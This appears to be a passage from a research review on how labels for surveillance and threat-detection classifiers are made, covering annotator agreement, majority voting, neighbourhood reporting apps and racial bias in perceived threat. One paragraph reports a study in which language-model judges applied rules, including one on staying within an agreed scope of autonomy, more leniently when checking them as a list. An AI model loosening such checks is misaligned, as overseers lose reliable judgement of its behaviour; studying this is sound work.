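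The test favours normative labels to some extent, because it treats the normative group's verdicts as ground truth. Balagopalan and colleagues call the gap a measurement error, which assumes that those verdicts are what a developer wants to measure. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes this kind of assumption explicit by modelling each label as a noisy reading of a true one. It also offers a way to assess whether a task has one truth for everybody or a separate one for each annotator. A school that wants to predict which meals its staff would reject needs normative labels, but a researcher counting plates with fried food does not. The experiment shows that feature labels are harsher than people's verdicts, but whether the harsher labels are mistaken depends on their purpose.

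### Why feature labels come out harsher

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong description is only a mistake about the world, while a wrong verdict may harm someone. A little decision theory shows how this would work. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability p that an object breaks the rule. A wrongful accusation has cost A, and a missed violation has cost M. Answering "violation" has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and answering "no violation" has an expected cost of pM. The annotator should answer "violation" only if

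p > A / (A + M).

If wrongly applying a label is as bad as wrongly withholding it, the threshold for applying it is 0.5. If a wrongful accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to 0.75. An annotator who is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short would then mark "short skirt" when asked for a description, but "no violation" when asked for a verdict. This explanation is consistent with the larger gaps between the two kinds of label on disputed objects. It is still a hypothesis, since Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens".

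A person who judges whether someone broke a rule can also consider the rule's purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people stories about rules such as a restaurant's ban on dogs, which was meant to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. In one story a blind man brings a well-trained guide dog, and in another a customer brings a badly behaved monkey. Both the text of the rule and its purpose affected whether people thought someone had broken it. Feature labels can be too lenient as well as too harsh, because an annotator who only answers "Is there a dog?" has to flag the guide dog and pass the monkey.

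An excuse can also change the label. *Excuse Validation*, by Turri and Blouw, reports seven experiments in which roughly half of people denied that someone who blamelessly broke a rule had broken it. They think people do this to avoid blaming the person indirectly. In a later cross-cultural study, Turri observes that it is obvious in the abstract that someone who breaks a rule unintentionally still breaks it, but that people change their answer when they consider particular cases. Developers write definitions in the abstract, so an annotator looking at one person in one clip may not label a blameless violation that the definition covers.

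Excuses probably explain little of the original gap. Meals had one of the largest differences, even though a photograph of a plate of chips shows nobody to excuse. Doubt about what counts as "a significant amount" is a better explanation for meals. Excuses could matter much more in surveillance footage, where people have reasons for what they do.

Splitting a judgement into parts may also increase the number of violations recorded. If an annotator wrongly marks each absent feature 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, three questions produce at least one false yes in about 14% of blameless cases (1 − 0.95³). This cannot fully explain the experiment's results, because the groups also differed on single features.

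A similar effect appeared in a study that asked language models only for verdicts, not facts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six models check 500 conversations for violations of 57 rules for AI behaviour, adapted from OpenAI's published specification. The models checked each rule separately and also checked the whole list at once. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, nearly always more lenient when the rule was part of the list. With two rules, the overall verdict conflicted with the separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations, and with all 57 it did so in 40% to 80%.

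When a model went through the whole list, its overall verdict almost always followed from its answers on the individual rules. The answers themselves had changed, much as Balagopalan's normative group reported fewer features. But Liao and colleagues consider this leniency dangerous because some of the rules are supposed to be absolute. One rule that models applied less strictly in the list requires a model to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. For a rule like that, separate checks may be better because they are stricter.

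### Loitering for more than ten minutes

Suppose a developer defines loitering as standing in one place for more than ten minutes, a type of time limit that operators in London have used. A woman stands outside a station for twelve minutes, checks her phone, greets a friend and leaves.

An annotator who marks features only has to time the woman's wait. The answer is yes, so the clip enters the training set as loitering. The feature is hardly in doubt, which leaves no room for the benefit of the doubt that people may have given to borderline skirts and meals. But the annotator has nowhere to record that the woman was waiting for someone. An annotator who reads the rule and judges whether she broke it could also answer yes, since the rule is clear. But if people treat her wait like the blameless violations in Turri and Blouw's experiments, many would answer no.

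With feature labels, every wait of more than ten minutes is labelled 1. No example shows an acceptable long wait, so even a classifier that could recognise a reunion between friends would not learn to treat that wait differently. With normative labels, annotators label some long waits 0, and the classifier can learn what distinguishes them. That might be a suitcase or a glance at the departures board, but it might also be the age or clothing of the people whom annotators tend to excuse.

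The time limit also excludes people a guard might think the rule was meant to catch. Someone who watches a row of parked bicycles for nine minutes, walks round the block and comes back has not loitered under this definition.

As with the wheelchairs labelled abnormal, the label causes harm when a guard reads the alert as an accusation. An alert that gave the duration without the word "loitering" would imply less about the person.

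### What carries over to surveillance

The four rules were invented, and the annotators' answers had no real consequences. The annotators were online workers, who may judge differently from guards or police officers. They labelled photographs and short texts, which show little of what happened before or after. The researchers also chose objects that arguably had at least one of the features, so borderline cases were probably more common than in everyday life.

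Fewer borderline cases should make the average gap smaller. But because real offences are rare, even a small gap can produce many false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 clips, each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate adds 999 false alarms.

The direction of the gap is also uncertain, because the threshold depends on which mistake the annotator fears more. Someone judging school meals may worry more about being unfair. Someone looking for a knife attack may think a miss is nine times as bad as a needless check, which lowers the threshold to 0.1 and makes the verdict harsher than the description. GPT-4's advice to call the police about the doorbell clip went in this direction. It would therefore be a mistake to correct feature labels by a fixed amount on the assumption that people are always more lenient.

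There is more support for the broader finding that answers to one question cannot safely replace answers to another. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they labelled the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All five groups got the same definitions, and only the layout and order of the questions varied. The share of hate speech labels was 26.8% when both questions were on one screen and 33.5% when annotators checked a whole batch for hate speech before starting on offensive language. Classifiers trained on the five sets of labels also differed. For offensive language, the classifier trained on the single-screen labels disagreed with the other four more than those four disagreed with each other.

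When language models replace human annotators, the labels still depend on the task design. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), seven language models labelled the same tweets under 12 task designs. The estimated share of hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design, although the definitions again stayed the same. Among designs that did not ask for confidence scores, the models' results varied 1.4 times as much as the human results for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive but raised the share that the models did, so a pilot study with human annotators may not predict how a model will respond.

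### The case for descriptive labels

Anyone with the footage, including a second annotator, can check whether a person stood outside a station for twelve minutes. The person who triggered the alert can contest the measurement by showing that the clock was wrong or that the system confused two people. That person has much less to dispute if the label records only "broke the rule". Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which question wording and order affected answers about opinions more than answers about facts.

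Descriptive labels also limit annotators' discretion. If annotators can choose which long waits to excuse, they might excuse a man in a suit but not a teenager in a tracksuit. A time limit treats both the same, and if it seems too strict, the operator can change it openly.

These advantages depend on the feature. "Appears aggressive" and "threatening" counted as factual features in Balagopalan's experiment, but they can't be objectively measured, and neither can the "abnormal" body language in USE50k. A measurable feature can also be a poor proxy, as arrests are for reoffending.

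Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the questions they asked annotators, and that users at least test a system on normative labels from the setting where they will use it. At the station, the training labels could remain durations, which people can check, while a separate group watches a sample of the resulting alerts and judges whether each person broke the rule. The operator could use the share of alerts they reject to estimate how often the time limit flags someone who didn't break the rule.

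## How far people agree on what is suspicious or threatening

People disagree even when they answer the same labelling question about the same clip. Measured agreement on surveillance video and online threats ranges from a kappa of about 0.2 to about 0.95. A low kappa can mean that annotators have different views of what is suspicious, or that the material did not show them what they needed to know.

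### Marking the same videos again

Liu and colleagues had new annotators mark when the abnormal events start and end in the test videos of UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and MSAD. Each dataset then had four rounds of labels, including the original labels and, for UCF-Crime, a set made by another team. One person did each new round.

The researchers compared four rounds at once using Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. The table also gives the standard deviation between annotators' marked times for the median video.

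| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Spread in start time | 0.50 s | 0.44 s | 0.27 s |
| Spread in end time | 5.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.83 s |
| Spread in total duration | 6.56 s | 5.39 s | 1.32 s |

The lowest kappa between any two annotators was 0.382. All these figures measure agreement only on when something abnormal happened, because the instructions told annotators that every video contained at least one abnormal segment. They mostly agreed on when an event began but differed on when it ended. According to Liu and colleagues, some marked only the most striking moments while others marked the whole event, and some included the aftermath.

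A difference of a few seconds in the labels can change which detector appears best. On UCF-Crime, GlanceVAD had the highest AUC against the original labels, at 93.7. When the researchers averaged its results over all the rounds, it scored 90.6 and fell to third. They had already excluded three categories from this comparison because the labels were too doubtful.

A separate group of annotators sorted all 950 abnormal videos in UCF-Crime into 14 categories, one of which was "normal", without knowing that every video came from the abnormal half of the dataset. They judged at least 30% of the videos in each of the dataset's stealing, shoplifting and burglary categories to be normal.

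### Three sources of disagreement

The thefts are hard to recognise because the videos don't show the facts needed to identify them. Someone who takes a T-shirt from a shop may be a thief or an employee, and the footage doesn't show who works there. In another of the disputed videos, a group of people carry things out of a home, with no sign that they broke in. Two annotators with the same definition of theft can give different answers because each has to guess who owns the goods. Asking more people to watch the video would not settle the matter without other evidence, such as a staff list or a receipt.

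Annotators who have the same information can still disagree about when an event ends, because they use different conventions. One may stop marking a fight at the last blow, and another when the injured person gets up. A written rule would make their labels agree, and for many purposes either endpoint would do.

People can also disagree about values. *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of people "loitering" in a car park at night, whom some viewers will find more suspicious than others do. Some of that difference may come from different guesses about what the people are doing. But two viewers who knew that a man had no errand in the car park could still disagree about whether that was a reason to alert anyone. A rule could make their labels match, but it would have to adopt one viewer's judgement over the other's.

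A single kappa combines disagreement from all these sources. Liu and colleagues partly separated them by using two tasks. In one, they told annotators that each video contained an anomaly, so the annotators mainly had to decide its limits. The other, a sorting task, revealed disagreement caused by missing facts. Neither task measured disagreement over values separately.

Agreement can be very high when the relevant facts are visible and nobody has to mark an end point. For *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), two annotators judged whether clips from XD-Violence warranted a review. The first decided on 97 of 100 clips and matched the dataset's labels with a kappa of 0.95. The second decided on 48 of 50 and matched the labels on all 48. These figures exclude "unsure" answers. One of those was for a clip of a dead whale that burst while someone was cutting it open,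 which was an explosion but put nobody in danger.

Annotators of the same dataset reached a kappa of 0.68 when they had to mark the times of events. XD-Violence may also be easier to judge than security footage because many of its clips come from films, whose makers usually want the audience to understand what is happening. The clips also have sound, which a camera without a microphone would not record. The first annotator relied on sound or speech for 86% of the clips that seemed to need a review.

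### CCTV operators and untrained viewers

A developer might hope that CCTV operators would agree more than other people about what is suspicious, because judging it is their job. Howard and colleagues compared 11 operators from Manchester City Council's control room with 33 students. Both groups watched the same 40 one-minute clips of real city footage, and the operators watched another 40. Viewers pushed a joystick further forward the more suspicious the events seemed. The instructions described suspicious events as ones that might lead the viewer to alert the authorities, so the question was normative.

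The operators and students rated the shared clips about equally suspicious on average. The operators' ratings were closer together at any given moment, with an average range of 2.3 compared with 2.8 for the students. The operators also tended to look at the same part of the picture, with a gaze spread of 18.8% of the display compared with 22.0% for the students.

The difference in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. If the range is the gap between the highest and lowest ratings, it will tend to be wider in a larger group. If ratings follow a bell curve, 33 people would span about 1.3 times as much as 11 equally consistent people, and the students' range was only 1.2 times the operators'. The gaze result is more convincing because it uses the spread of the middle half of viewers, which does not grow with group size in this way. The operators also knew these streets and worked in the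 same control room, so they may have shared habits that operators in another city would not have.

Howard and colleagues did not score anyone's accuracy, because they think no rating of suspiciousness can be objectively correct. They cite an earlier experiment in which viewers' moods affected their ratings in the same task. Their study therefore provides evidence about whether operators are more like one another, but not about whether they are better at recognising suspicious behaviour.

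Predictions of violence can be scored because a fight either followed or did not. In *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*, Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024) showed 11 operators and 10 novices 36 clips from British streets, each 16 seconds long. Nine of the clips stopped just before a fight. The others showed confrontations, playful behaviour or nothing in particular, in similar places and at similar times of day. After each clip, viewers rated how likely it was to end in violence on a scale from 1 to 6.

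The researchers compared which parts of the picture different people looked at. For simple features such as colour and motion, the average correlation between two viewers was 0.35 among operators and 0.32 among novices. For features related to objects, it was 0.69 among operators and 0.67 among novices. Both differences between operators and novices were small but statistically significant. The operators had about 10,000 hours of experience on average, but only four had received formal training in detecting suspicious behaviour, so most had learned by practice.

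Evidence is mixed on whether operators predict violence better than novices. Peng and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of the same experiment found operators more sensitive to harmful intentions. They also cite a study of 50 professional observers and 50 novices that found no difference between the groups, and a smaller study in which both groups performed at chance.

In *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025) searched for experiments on whether trained staff can recognise concealed weapons or imminent crimes from how people move. Only four of 14,812 records qualified.

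| Paper | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blechko and colleagues, 2008 | Tell whether a person on CCTV carries a gun or a harmless object | No significant difference between 8 operators and 8 lay people |
| Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, 2017 | Predict crimes from real CCTV footage | Police officers 55.7% correct, members of the public 49.6% |
| Sweet and colleagues, 2017 | Detect a hidden handgun, or a dangerous device in a backpack | Officers and students slightly above chance in two experiments, at chance in the third |
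| Sweet and colleagues, 2023 | Tell whether a person is hiding a handkerchief | Both groups poor, officers worse than students |

Adiarte and colleagues conclude that most participants performed at chance and that trained personnel did little better than lay people. The 2017 experiments did find a small advantage over guessing, so "at chance" slightly understates those results. The tasks also differ a great deal, so someone who cannot spot a hidden handkerchief might still recognise the start of a fight.

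The studies give more support to the idea that experience makes observers alike than to the idea that it makes them right. If two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability a, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Two police officers who were each right on 55.7% of clips would agree on about 51% of them if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 80%, they would both be wrong on about 34%. A developer who replaced students with experienced operators could therefore see kappa rise because the new annotators made the same mistakes as one another.

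### Threats in text

A written threat can name the speaker, the violent act and the target in one sentence, which leaves less for the annotator to guess. *THREAT* (Hammer, Riegler and colleagues, 2019) presents a corpus of around 30,000 sentences from comments on eight YouTube videos about subjects such as immigration and halal slaughter. Each sentence is labelled as a violent threat or not. The label also covers support for a threat, as *Threat detection in online discussions* (Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2016) explains.

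The agreement figure comes from an earlier version of the corpus. In *Automatic Detection of Hateful Comments in Online Discussion*, Hammer (2017) reports that a second person labelled 120 sentences, 20 of which the main annotator had marked as violent. The two gave the same label to 98% of the sentences, and each found 20 threats. This implies that each marked one sentence as a threat that the other did not, which gives a kappa of about 0.94.

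This is strong agreement, but the sample was small and one in six of its sentences was a threat, compared with 4.8% of the 28,643 sentences in the version that Wester and colleagues used. The second annotator found one threat among the 100 sentences that the first had not labelled as threats. At that rate, the whole corpus would contain about 270 more disputed sentences, about a fifth of the number labelled as threats (1,384). This estimate is very rough because it is based on one sentence, but it shows how rare disagreements could add up across the full dataset.

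Some of the agreement may also result from a rule for doubtful cases. Hammer's annotators marked a sentence "not violent" if they could not decide, for instance because the language was very poor or the sentence belonged to a longer argument. *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media* (2020) does the opposite for tweets, labeling an ambiguous one-word threat "dangerous". Annotators could agree perfectly under either rule, yet the same message could be labeled "not violent" in one dataset and "dangerous" in the other.

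Labels that require a finer judgement tend to produce less agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral reached a kappa of 0.50. The average kappa for judging whether hateful tweets were violent was 0.67, but it ranged from 0.45 to 0.79 across languages.

The lowest agreement comes from a project on young people in Chicago with ties to gangs. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) asked two pairs of people to label 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. One pair were African American community experts found through a local violence-prevention organisation. The researchers gave them no definitions because they wanted to learn from them what the categories meant. The other pair were social work students, one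 African American and one white, who received training in the local context and spent a week observing some of the users' profiles.

| Correlation between labels | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and student | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Expert and expert | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students and experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The students and experts agreed well about grief and drugs, so careless work cannot explain the low figures for aggression. The two students disagreed about aggression on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the experts, but they marked only 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets as aggressive, while the experts marked 13.4% and 20.3%. These rates imply that both students chose "aggression" for only about one in seven of the tweets that at least one of them had marked (kappa roughly 0.23). For the experts, the share was about 43% (kappa roughly 0.53).

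Interviews with the experts explained some of the differences. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down" a sign, which shows disrespect. They also recognised people and places. One expert identified a handmade card as a kind that prisoners send, and both recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. Viewers needed local knowledge to interpret the evidence in these pictures.

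Students and experts disagreed about aggression on 42% of the tweets that showed a hand gesture, compared with 19% of all tweets. The students disagreed with each other no more often when a gesture was present, because neither treated it as a sign of aggression. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed the problem.

Values may also have contributed. In about 95% of the cases where the two groups disagreed about aggression, the experts saw it and the students did not. Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat could have lethal consequences for people the experts know, whereas the students may have been wary of reinforcing stereotypes about communities of color. The experts would then consider a miss worse than the students would and, by the earlier calculation, need less evidence to apply the label. The study cannot separate this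 explanation from the experts' greater knowledge. Researchers could test it by telling the students what each gesture meant and checking how much of the gap remained.

Other work on the same Chicago network found much higher agreement. In *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), two social work students sorted tweets into aggression, grief and other with a kappa of 0.62. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) reports a kappa of 0.94 for aggression labels assigned by social work researchers who had been studying these gangs. Patton and colleagues used only tweets with images, which may be harder to interpret, and their experts had no shared definition. Because these results differ so much, a developer cannot expect a kappa for "aggression" from one project to hold for another team or another set of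 tweets.

### What a majority vote discards

Developers often collect several labels for each example and keep the one that most annotators chose. If three out of five annotators call a clip suspicious, it gets a label of 1 in the training set, the same label as a clip that all five called suspicious. Training then pushes the classifier's score for both clips towards 1, although two annotators disagreed about the first.

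Voting corrects careless mistakes well. If annotators can see the correct answer to a question and each independently gets it right 80% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 94% of the time. But if the picture doesn't show who owns a box, all five are guessing from the same incomplete evidence, so their guesses are not independent and a vote cannot supply the missing fact. If they split three to two because their values differ, the minority has not made a mistake for the vote to correct.

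The result of a close vote also depends on who is on the panel. If 60% of all possible annotators would call a clip suspicious, a random panel of five would label it "suspicious" by majority vote about 68% of the time. Two such panels would give the clip opposite labels about 43% of the time. The finished dataset would not show that the label was in doubt.

*Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) applied a majority rule to 30,000 posts, counting a post as violent if at least two annotators did. Only 243 posts met that threshold. Under this rule, a post that only one annotator took for a real threat gets the same label as small talk, though the paper credits the vote with resolving borderline cases consistently.

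Voting removes more disagreement in some categories than in others. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) report votes for the same 1,851 Chicago tweets, each with four or five sets of labels from students and community experts.

| Category | Tweets marked by at least one annotator | Tweets marked by a majority | Share removed by the vote |
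|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 457 | 185 | 60% |
| Loss | 397 | 308 | 22% |
| Substance use | 365 | 268 | 27% |

Mistakes probably explain why some of the 272 tweets lost their aggression label, since the experts admitted that they had sometimes selected the wrong category. Others may have contained a gesture that only an expert understood. The totals do not show how many tweets belong to each group, which is a reason to keep the individual labels. Liu and colleagues rejected voting because it loses information, and scored each detector separately against every round of labels.

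A vote also gives everyone equal weight, whatever they know. If three students and two community experts voted on a photograph of someone making a gang sign, the students would decide the label even though they could not read the sign.

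## How demographic skew enters the labels

Labelling mistakes do more harm when they fall mostly on one group of people. This skew can enter at four points. Residents and shopkeepers decide whom to film and report. Viewers may see more threat in an action when a Black person performs it. Annotators' beliefs affect their answers, so the labels depend partly on who is chosen to annotate. Some systems also take part of their evidence from another model, such as one that infers emotions from faces, and that model may be wrong more often about some faces than others.

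### Who gets filmed and reported

On Neighbors, an app run by Amazon's doorbell-camera company, Ring, residents post clips and warnings for people nearby. Users write the titles and choose the categories, so each post is a kind of label. Calacci, Shen and Pentland (2022), in *The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell*, mapped the app's use across the continental United States and examined Los Angeles in detail. They found that users present the people in their videos as criminal and suspicious, and that a neighbourhood's racial make-up has a significant effect on how much its residents post. They also found some evidence of racial gatekeeping, in which residents use the app to police who belongs in an area, particularly in white neighbourhoods that border non-white ones.

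The Markup's *Accidental Spies* (2023) quotes a 2018 post about a "Hispanic man with sleeping bag". The man, who was near a driveway, said he sat on the bag when he hiked. The residents told him to leave, saying he didn't belong there, and a neighbour followed him down the street. The post describes no crime, and the user filed it under "stranger".

Residents' suspicions can reach the police as crime reports. The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023) examined alerts that Ring's Neighbors app had emailed to the Los Angeles police over about two years. It compared a random sample of 1,000 alerts with California's criminal code. More than 30% described no criminal act, although Neighbors had said that it forwarded only posts classified as crime. Theft accounted for 38% of the sample and suspicious behaviour for 16%. A developer who used these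 alerts as examples of crime would be training a classifier partly on residents' suspicions.

The supply of clips also depends on who owns a camera and uses the app. In 2019, the richest parts of Los Angeles produced 3.5 posts per 1,000 residents and the poorest produced 0.5. The richest areas had 2.4 reports of simple assault per 1,000 people, while the poorest had 8.7. The richest areas therefore produced about 25 times as many posts per reported assault. That comparison probably exaggerates the skew, because many posts are about theft. The Markup found that reports of car break-ins, a common subject on the app, did not vary significantly with income, so the richest areas would have about seven times as many posts per reported break-in.

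Richer areas posted more in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Fresno and Houston, but in 13 other cities income and posting had no significant relationship, and in five others poorer areas posted more. A developer therefore could not correct a national collection of clips with one adjustment for income.

Several counts suggest that people of colour are over-represented among those residents call suspicious. Vice's *Amazon's Home Security Company Is Turning Everyone Into Cops* describes a review of more than 100 Neighbors posts around Williamsburg, Brooklyn, in which most of the people reported as suspicious were people of colour. Axios' *Amazon's neighborhood watch app raises discrimination, privacy fears* (2019) cites a 2015 finding that Black people made up almost 70% of the "suspicious" people discussed in a group chat between shops and police in Georgetown, a wealthy part of Washington, D.C.

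Interpreting these figures requires knowing who passed the cameras or visited the shops. If 30% of Georgetown's shoppers were Black, a 70% share would mean that chat participants discussed Black shoppers at more than five times the rate of other shoppers. If 60% were Black, the ratio would be about 1.6. By contrast, when Jain and colleagues sampled Ring clips at random from three metropolitan areas, they found so few dark-skinned people that they had to look for more by hand. Even then, dark-skinned people appeared in only 28.9% of the final 928 clips. Their sample included ordinary visits as well as thefts and break-ins, so it does not contradict the counts of people called suspicious.

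Uneven reporting can bias a classifier even if every label is correct. Suppose half the clips in a "theft" class show people from one group, because residents post that group's thefts more often. In an equally large "normal" class, a fifth of the clips show people from that group. A classifier given only a person's group would estimate the chance of theft at 71% for that group (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2)) and 38% for everyone else. Training therefore rewards the classifier for using any feature that reveals the group.

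In 2021, Ring began requiring users to base posts on actions they had observed or recorded, rather than on what they found suspicious. The rule in effect asks for descriptive labels, which may make the wording more factual, but it does not change where the cameras are or whose actions a resident chooses to report.

Similar patterns exist outside Ring. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, audited a Los Angeles police programme that encouraged people to report suspicious activity. According to The Markup, close to 60% of the reports came from predominantly white communities, and about half were unfounded. CSMaP's *Where Do Nextdoor Communities Exist and What Do These Communities Talk About?* reports that posts about potentially suspicious people or activities attract the most engagement on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network. A dataset of the most popular posts would therefore contain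 a disproportionate number of suspicions, from neighbourhoods that tend to be whiter and wealthier than average.

### Race and perceived threat

Even if cameras covered everyone equally, the labels would not necessarily be equal, because viewers may judge the same action differently depending on who performs it. Duncan (1976) had white students watch a heated discussion that ended in an ambiguous shove. When a Black man shoved a white man, 75% classed it as violent behaviour, compared with 17% when a white man shoved a Black man. The students sorted behaviour into set categories as they watched, much as a video annotator does. *He was the one with the gun!* reports that Sagar and Schofield (1980) found a similar effect among preadolescents, who rated ambiguous behaviour as more aggressive when a Black person performed it.

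Later experiments used a video game in which players had to decide quickly whether to shoot a man holding either a gun or a harmless object. Correll and colleagues (2002) found that players were more likely to shoot an unarmed man by mistake if he was Black. A meta-analysis by Mekawi and Bresin (2015) found that the effects in this research are real but small on average. People were slightly quicker to shoot armed Black targets, by 0.13 of a standard deviation, and slightly slower to decide against shooting unarmed ones, by 0.11. In a more realistic simulator, James, Vila and Daratha (2013) found that participants took longer to shoot Black suspects. Participants in these tasks also have only about a second to decide, whereas an annotator can usually replay a clip.

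Annotators could also label someone "threatening" because they misjudge his size or strength. *Racial Bias in Judgments of Physical Size and Formidability* (Wilson, Hugenberg and Rule, 2017) reports seven studies in which people judged young Black men to be taller, heavier, stronger and more capable of harm than young white men. The bias persisted when the researchers used photographs of men with comparable upper-body strength. The bias also made participants more willing to justify hypothetical force against Black suspects.

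*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Size and Strength*, a follow-up with 1,032 people in one study and 303 in another, suggests that raters relied mainly on people's actual physical features, although race had some effect. Stereotypes sometimes made the average judgement of a group more accurate, because they matched real differences between groups. But an annotator could still judge a small man to be larger than he is because of his race.

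The largest experiment cited here on suspicion itself found no average effect of race. In *Making the call*, Sola and Kubrin (2023) played 2,038 Americans a 27-second recording in which a car alarm wakes the listener, who looks out and sees two young men arguing by the car. The recording described the men as either white or Black. In the ambiguous version, the listener can't work out what is happening. In the serious version, one man holds what appears to be a gun and breaks a car window. Participants then rated the threat and their desire to call the police from 0 to 100.

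| Average rating | Men described as white | Men described as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, ambiguous version | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Threat, serious version | 72.5 | 74.1 |
| Desire to call police, ambiguous version | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Desire to call police, serious version | 81.9 | 81.5 |

In the ambiguous version, the sample was large enough to rule out an average difference close to the gap in Duncan's experiment, though the standard errors allow for a difference of about four points in either direction. Participants may have hidden their reactions to race, although 88% showed little insight into the study's purpose. The experiment covered only one situation, and participants heard a description instead of seeing anyone, so annotators watching video could still respond differently.

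Age also affects threat ratings. In *Race and Gender-Based Perceptions of Older Septuagenarian Adults*, participants rated photographs of Black people in their seventies as less threatening than photographs of white people of that age. An audit that compared only "Black" with "white" could miss a bias against young men because it would average across ages.

If a stereotype affects labels, the effect is most likely to appear in unclear clips. Suppose an annotator considers a missed threat four times as bad as a wrongful accusation. By the earlier calculation, this annotator should apply the label when the probability of a threat exceeds 20%. The annotator watches two clips, each showing a person from a different group, and expects 5% of people in the first group and 8% in the second to be dangerous. Both people behave the same way, and the behaviour is four times as likely from a dangerous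 person as from a harmless one. After watching, the annotator should put the probability of a threat at 17% for the first person and 26% for the second, so only the second clip gets the label. If the clips showed an obvious knife attack, the probability would be near 100% for both people, and both clips would get the label.

### What annotators believe

Sola and Kubrin expected race to matter most in the ambiguous version, and it did so among participants with strong political views. When the two men were Black, very liberal participants rated the threat 16.3 points lower than people with less extreme views, while very conservative participants rated it 8.4 points higher. Their desire to call the police was 19.6 points lower and 13.9 points higher, respectively. The split did not appear when the men were white or when one seemed to have a gun.

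Two annotators from opposite ends of the political range could therefore differ by about 25 points on the same scene, even though the average for all participants barely changed with race. These estimates come from small subgroups, probably about 70 very liberal and 50 very conservative people, and the 8.4-point difference is only just statistically significant. But the researchers planned the comparison in advance, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by searching for one.

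The way annotators are recruited can affect their political mix. Sola and Kubrin's participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where researchers and developers often find annotators, and were more liberal and better educated than Americans in general. A security firm that used its own guards might get a different mix, and so different labels for an ambiguous scene with Black men, even with the same instructions.

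Research on offensive language has traced such differences into the training data and the finished classifier. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) studied collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for offensive or hateful language. Annotators more often labelled tweets as offensive when they were in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. On one collection, a classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the non-offensive tweets in this dialect, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. The researchers measured these errors against the annotators' own labels, so the classifier added bias beyond any in the labels.

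Sap and colleagues also told some annotators which dialect a tweet was probably written in. Those annotators were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive, which suggests that some of the original labels resulted from missing context.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and other colleagues asked 641 people to rate how toxic 15 posts were and measured the raters' beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. A developer could not correct both errors by making a classifier trained on these ratings stricter or more lenient overall, because reducing one error would worsen the other.

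Whether annotators' own race predicts their labels is less clear. White and non-white participants in Sola and Kubrin's experiment gave similar ratings overall, while women rated the threat 3.3 points higher than other participants. Wilson and colleagues cite some evidence that Black players of the shooting game show about as much bias as white players, but note that the studies were too small to compare the two groups reliably.

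In *What's in a face?*, people rated artificial faces with adjustable features. Wider noses and darker skin made faces seem both more threatening and more stereotypically Black, and the raters' race, age and gender did not seem to matter. Recruiting annotators from several racial groups may therefore do little to remove a stereotype they share. The Chicago community experts, by contrast, improved the labels because they knew what the gestures meant.

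### Emotion recognition as evidence of suspicion

Some systems use software to make some of the judgements about a scene. Rhue (2018) tested two commercial programs that inferred emotions from faces on 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's program rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as their smiles widened. Security footage contains many neutral, blurred or partly hidden faces, so the ambiguous cases are the most relevant to surveillance.

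Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its face-analysis service, and a test from 2018 cannot show how newer models behave. Emotion recognition is still part of the suspiciousness score that Yadav and Kumar published in 2025, which counts "suspicious emotions" as one of its five inputs. They trained their own network to recognise expressions, so Rhue's results may not apply to it. The network was correct on 97.6% of images in a dataset collected under controlled conditions, but only 72.2% and 64.5% in two harder datasets. None of these figures is broken down by race, so they do not show whether the network makes more errors on some racial groups than on others.

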